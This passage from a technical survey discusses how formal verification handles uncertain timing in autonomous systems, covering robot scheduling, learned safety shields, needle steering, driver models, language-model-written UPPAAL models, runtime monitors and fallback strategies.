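| At most *ε* on each move | *ε* times the number of moves both robots have made | the right order in every run | 0% |
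| A bell curve with standard deviation *σ* on each move | proportional to *σ* times the square root of that number | a chosen probability for each crossing, here 95% | about 0.7% |

Suppose two robots have each made 20 moves before they meet. If each move can be off by up to 0.1 seconds, the worst case requires a gap of 40 × 0.1 = 4 seconds. If the errors instead follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05 seconds, a gap of about half a second is enough 95% of the time, because early and late moves tend to cancel out. But with the smaller gap, some crossings can happen in the wrong order. At a rate of 0.7%, that would be about 7 in every 1,000 crossings.

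Because the gaps grow along each path, the framework replans every few seconds using the robots' actual arrival times. Once a robot reports its position, the uncertainty that built up over its last 20 moves doesn't carry over into the new plan.

Yan and colleagues compared their framework with an older one, ADG, in which a robot may enter a shared spot only after the other robot has reported leaving it. With ADG, robots never crossed in the wrong order under any of the noise models, and ADG doesn't need a noise model. But its robots averaged about 0.95 metres per second, compared with 1.01 in the new framework, and they stopped and restarted more often. When each move could be off by 0.1 seconds, the new framework's margins became so large that its robots stood idle for longer than those using ADG.

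The simulated errors came from the same noise models that the proofs assume, so the zeros confirm the calculations but don't show whether the models match real delays. Tests with six real robots are better evidence of that. The robots completed all their runs once the margin was large enough, though the tests covered only five plans. The proofs also assume that errors are independent, and the noise models leave out rare but very long delays. The guarantees therefore may not hold if a wireless network slows every robot at once or a robot breaks down. Chance-constrained networks, discussed earlier, have the same weakness.

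### Learning the model during operation

If there is no model to start with, an agent's own experience can supply one. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, build a shield while the agent is still learning its task:

1. Record what the agent did and what happened next.
2. Build a finite-state machine that reproduces every recorded result, treating two situations as the same state if their continuations look alike.
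3. Compute a shield from this machine by solving a safety game, as for an ordinary shield.
4. Let the agent continue with the new shield, and repeat the process as more records come in.

Because step 2 merges situations, the shield can block an action the agent has never tried if the machine treats it as equivalent to one that ended badly. The standard merging method treats situations as alike until a record shows a difference. Early in training, this made safe actions look dangerous and stopped the agent from exploring. Waga and colleagues therefore merge two situations only if they share a long stretch of matching behaviour. They also permit any action whose result is still unknown.

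In experiments, the shield significantly reduced the number of undesired events during training, and the final controllers were often better too. But the method does not guarantee safety. The learned machine matches only past records, which don't cover everything the system can do, and because the shield permits unknown actions, the first accident of each kind can still happen. For durations, the method has the same problem as relying on the longest observed value. If every recorded copy took less than 30 minutes, the learned machine contains no information about what happens after that.

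### Recomputing the strategy

An agent can also keep a simple model, compare it with reality as it goes, and compute a new strategy when the two disagree. *Online Strategy Synthesis for Safe and Optimized Control of Steerable Needles* (Lehmann, Rogalla and colleagues, 2021) applies this to a flexible medical needle that must reach a target without piercing an organ or hardened tissue. The needle bends as it moves, and nobody knows the position of every obstacle beforehand.

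UPPAAL Stratego computes a path that is safe under the current model. As the needle advances, a program compares its measured position with the plan. If they differ too much, the program updates the model and computes a new path. A rising force on the needle means it is pressing against different tissue, which stretches before it breaks. The needle then withdraws along the same path, and the program adds the obstacle to the model and tries again.

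Lehmann and colleagues distinguish two claims about safety. The first is that, because the solver is correct, each path is safe as long as the current model is right. The second is that the needle never enters a dangerous region if a warning zone surrounds every such region and the sensors always detect the zone in time. They consider these conditions reasonable because the tissue stretches 5 to 6 millimetres before it breaks, the needle moves only about 0.03 millimetres between measurements, and its measured position is off by at most 3 millimetres.

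The tests covered 29 settings with 20 runs each. The needle reached the target in 88% of runs based on computer-generated paths and 68% of those based on paths measured from real needles. The other runs ended back at the start or took more than 2 minutes. Computing a path took 2.4 seconds on average and never more than 7. The method can also miss a safe path that exists, a limitation noted in the paper.

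A needle can stop while the computer calculates a new path, but the deadline for the database move keeps getting closer. If the copy is still running at minute 31, the agent can recalculate with a longer bound, but at best it will learn how much of the 4 minutes is left. Recalculating helps most when the agent notices the problem early and can still choose another action.

### Models built with machine learning

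Some parts of a system are too complicated to model by hand. In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) used automata learning to model a human driver. Their driver was ACT-R, a computer simulation of human thinking, set up to follow another car. A learning program sent it different distances to the car ahead, recorded its responses and built a state machine with 13 states and 52 transitions. The researchers added the timing by hand, based on ACT-R's 50-millisecond thinking cycle and observed reaction times.

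UPPAAL TIGA then computed a strategy for a driving assistant that can accept the driver's choice, give a hint or brake. The strategy guarantees that the car never overtakes the one ahead before reaching its destination, provided the driver behaves like the learned machine. This machine approximates a simulation, which approximates a person, and either approximation could introduce an error.

During learning, the framework runs random tests to find inputs to which the machine and the simulated driver respond differently. After synthesis, it is meant to run the strategy with the full simulation and use any violation to improve the machine. Hajnorouzi and colleagues describe this second check but did not carry it out. Their printed sample of a run suggests it would be worthwhile. When the assistant accepts the driver's choice, the car's acceleration should equal the driver's, but it doesn't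 in two of the three rows where this happens, and the researchers don't explain why.

A language model can write the timed model. In *UPPAAi*, Dolog, Larsen and colleagues (2026) connected language models to UPPAAL so that a user can describe a system in ordinary words, get a model and a list of properties, and have UPPAAL check them. They tried it with Claude on seven cases, including a conveyor belt, a stormwater pond and a computer network with strict deadlines. Errors were found in three ways.

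In the network case, UPPAAL's results contradicted the language model's prediction. Claude had predicted a 1/64 probability (about 1.6%) that messages would miss their deadline when clocks were off by up to 3 units. Simulations gave 2.7% to 3.8%, and an exhaustive check found a second combination of clock errors that Claude had left out, so the correct probability was 2/64, or about 3.1%.

In the same case, results from UPPAAL's simulation engine conflicted three times with its exhaustive check or with predictions. Each conflict exposed a mistake in the version of the model that Claude had written for simulation.

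The third way was to break a model on purpose. The conveyor belt was supposed to push black boxes off and let red ones pass, but all the boxes shared one timer, so a second black box could reset it before the first reached the pusher. Claude gave each black box its own timer, and UPPAAL confirmed that the new model sorted every box correctly. Claude then put the single timer back to make sure the check failed again, because passing the check would not show that a model was correct if the broken model also passed.

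None of these methods can find a wrong duration bound. If someone typed 13 instead of 30 for the longest copy, the simulation engine and the exhaustive check would still agree, and a deliberately broken strategy would still fail. In the network case, the result depended on how Claude modelled timing errors. The schedule was safe if each device's clock was off by a steady amount of up to 2 units. When Claude modelled the errors as independent at every event, UPPAAL reported violations even with perfect clocks. Only someone who knows the real clocks can say which model is right, and Dolog and colleagues leave that judgement to the user. They also note that each case was a single session and that they gave opinions on the models' quality without measuring it.

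### Noticing that an assumption has failed

A monitor that checks only the deadline of the database move may not raise an alarm until minute 38. If it also checks the model's assumptions, it can report at minute 30 that the copy is taking too long, which leaves 4 minutes to start the switch-over safely. ContrAgent's contracts, described earlier, likewise state assumptions separately from guarantees.

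Some formal methods offer no useful response when a delay falls outside the model. The translation of STNUs into timed games described earlier, for example, counts a broken bound as a win for the agent, but a real agent still has to do something. The operator therefore needs to prepare a response in advance and connect it to the monitor.

An earlier warning leaves more responses available. Suppose the copying tool reports at minute 18 that it has moved half the data. At that speed, the copy will end at minute 36. If the agent is allowed to stop the copy and restore the backup, it can still do so safely, because the latest safe time to start a restore is minute 19. The restore would finish by minute 33 and the switch-over by minute 39. If the agent instead waits until the copy exceeds its bound at minute 30, it will be 11 minutes too late to start the restore.

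A forecast like this can be wrong, since the copy might speed up. But a false alarm wastes only the work already done on the copy, while a missed alarm can make the whole move fail.

### When a safe fallback exists

A fallback is an action prepared for the case where the main strategy's assumptions fail. It needs its own proof that doesn't rely on the failed assumption. For the database move, an engineer can check the fallback with a second timed game in which the copy may take forever and the only goal is that users never reach incomplete or stale data. The agent wins if it is allowed to abandon the move, because users can stay on the old server indefinitely. A combined strategy would follow the original plan until minute 34 and abandon the move if the switch-over hasn't started by then.

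The original rules require the switch-over to finish by minute 40, so they allow no such fallback. If the copy ends at minute 36, every choice breaks a rule or risks breaking one. The fallback exists only because the operator has accepted abandonment as a safe outcome.

Once the switch-over begins, the agent also loses the option of leaving users where they were, unless the system has a tested way to reverse the step. Without one, the agent can't fall back on that option if the switch-over takes 9 minutes instead of 6. The bound on the switch-over time therefore needs to be set more carefully than the bound on the copy time, even though the copy time varies more.

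The needle and the warehouse robots have fallbacks that suit their surroundings. The needle can withdraw along the path it took in, which should still be safe if the tissue hasn't moved. Lehmann and colleagues planned later work on organs that move with breathing. For the robots, the proofs assume that each one can always wait at the next point on its path. A delivery drone with an almost empty battery has no such fallback, because hovering uses the energy it needs to land.

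### A deadline that depends on speed and distance

The database move has the same 40-minute deadline in every run, while in the roadside system of Nikou and colleagues, the deadline depends on the emergency vehicle's distance and speed. If the vehicle requests a green light at distance *d* and speed *v*, the system has at most *d*/*v* to decide. This is about 10.8 seconds at 150 metres and 50 kilometres per hour, but only 0.65 seconds at 20 metres and 110 kilometres per hour.

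Before answering a request, the system checks that the vehicle is registered and that nobody has tampered with the roadside computer. The second check, called attestation, uses evidence that a security chip refreshes every 2 seconds. The system grants the request only if the evidence shows no tampering, the evidence is recent enough and the decision comes in time. Otherwise, it refuses and records which condition failed.

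In metric temporal logic, as used by tools such as MonPoly, a rule's time limits must be fixed numbers. The researchers therefore propose calculating the deadline when the request arrives and recording it with the request, so that a monitor only has to compare two times.

In the study, evidence counted as recent enough if its age at the moment of decision was no more than *d*/*v*. Let *T* be the time between refreshes, *φ* the fraction of *T* that has passed when the request arrives, and *L* the time the decision takes. The vehicle must then send its request from a distance of at least

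*v* · (*φT* + *L*).

In 95% of the quiet trials, *L* was no more than about 0.56 seconds. At 110 kilometres per hour, this gives a minimum distance of 17 metres with brand-new evidence and 78 metres with evidence that is 2 seconds old. The system's settings allow up to 10 seconds between refreshes, which would require 323 metres. These distances are not guarantees, because they exclude the slowest 5% of decisions. They are also underestimates, because a real traffic controller needs additional time to change the lights and clear the crossing.

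Nikou and colleagues calculated the outcome for 60 combinations of distance, speed and evidence age, using decision times from real security hardware and traffic from a simulator. The 95% standard was met by 46 combinations with a refresh every 2 seconds, but by only 24 with a refresh every 10 seconds. When every decision took five times as long and the refresh stayed at 2 seconds, 27 combinations met the standard. An operator can change the refresh interval in a settings file, whereas faster decisions may need new hardware.

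The choice of limits can also hide the cause of a failure. The evidence is always older than the request, so by the time a decision is late, the evidence has exceeded its age limit too. The system reports old evidence first, so it never reports a late decision. An operator who relied on these reports might keep shortening the refresh interval when the problem was a slow network.

The shortest time allowed in any of the 60 combinations was 654.5 milliseconds. A designer who used the longest quiet trial, 624.2 milliseconds, as an upper bound could have proved that no decision would be late. The 656.2-millisecond trial on the flooded network would have broken that guarantee.

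When the system refuses a request, the lights don't change and traffic at the intersection stays safe. But the emergency vehicle doesn't get its green light, which may put a patient in the ambulance at risk. Someone who can flood the network could cause such a refusal without forging any evidence.
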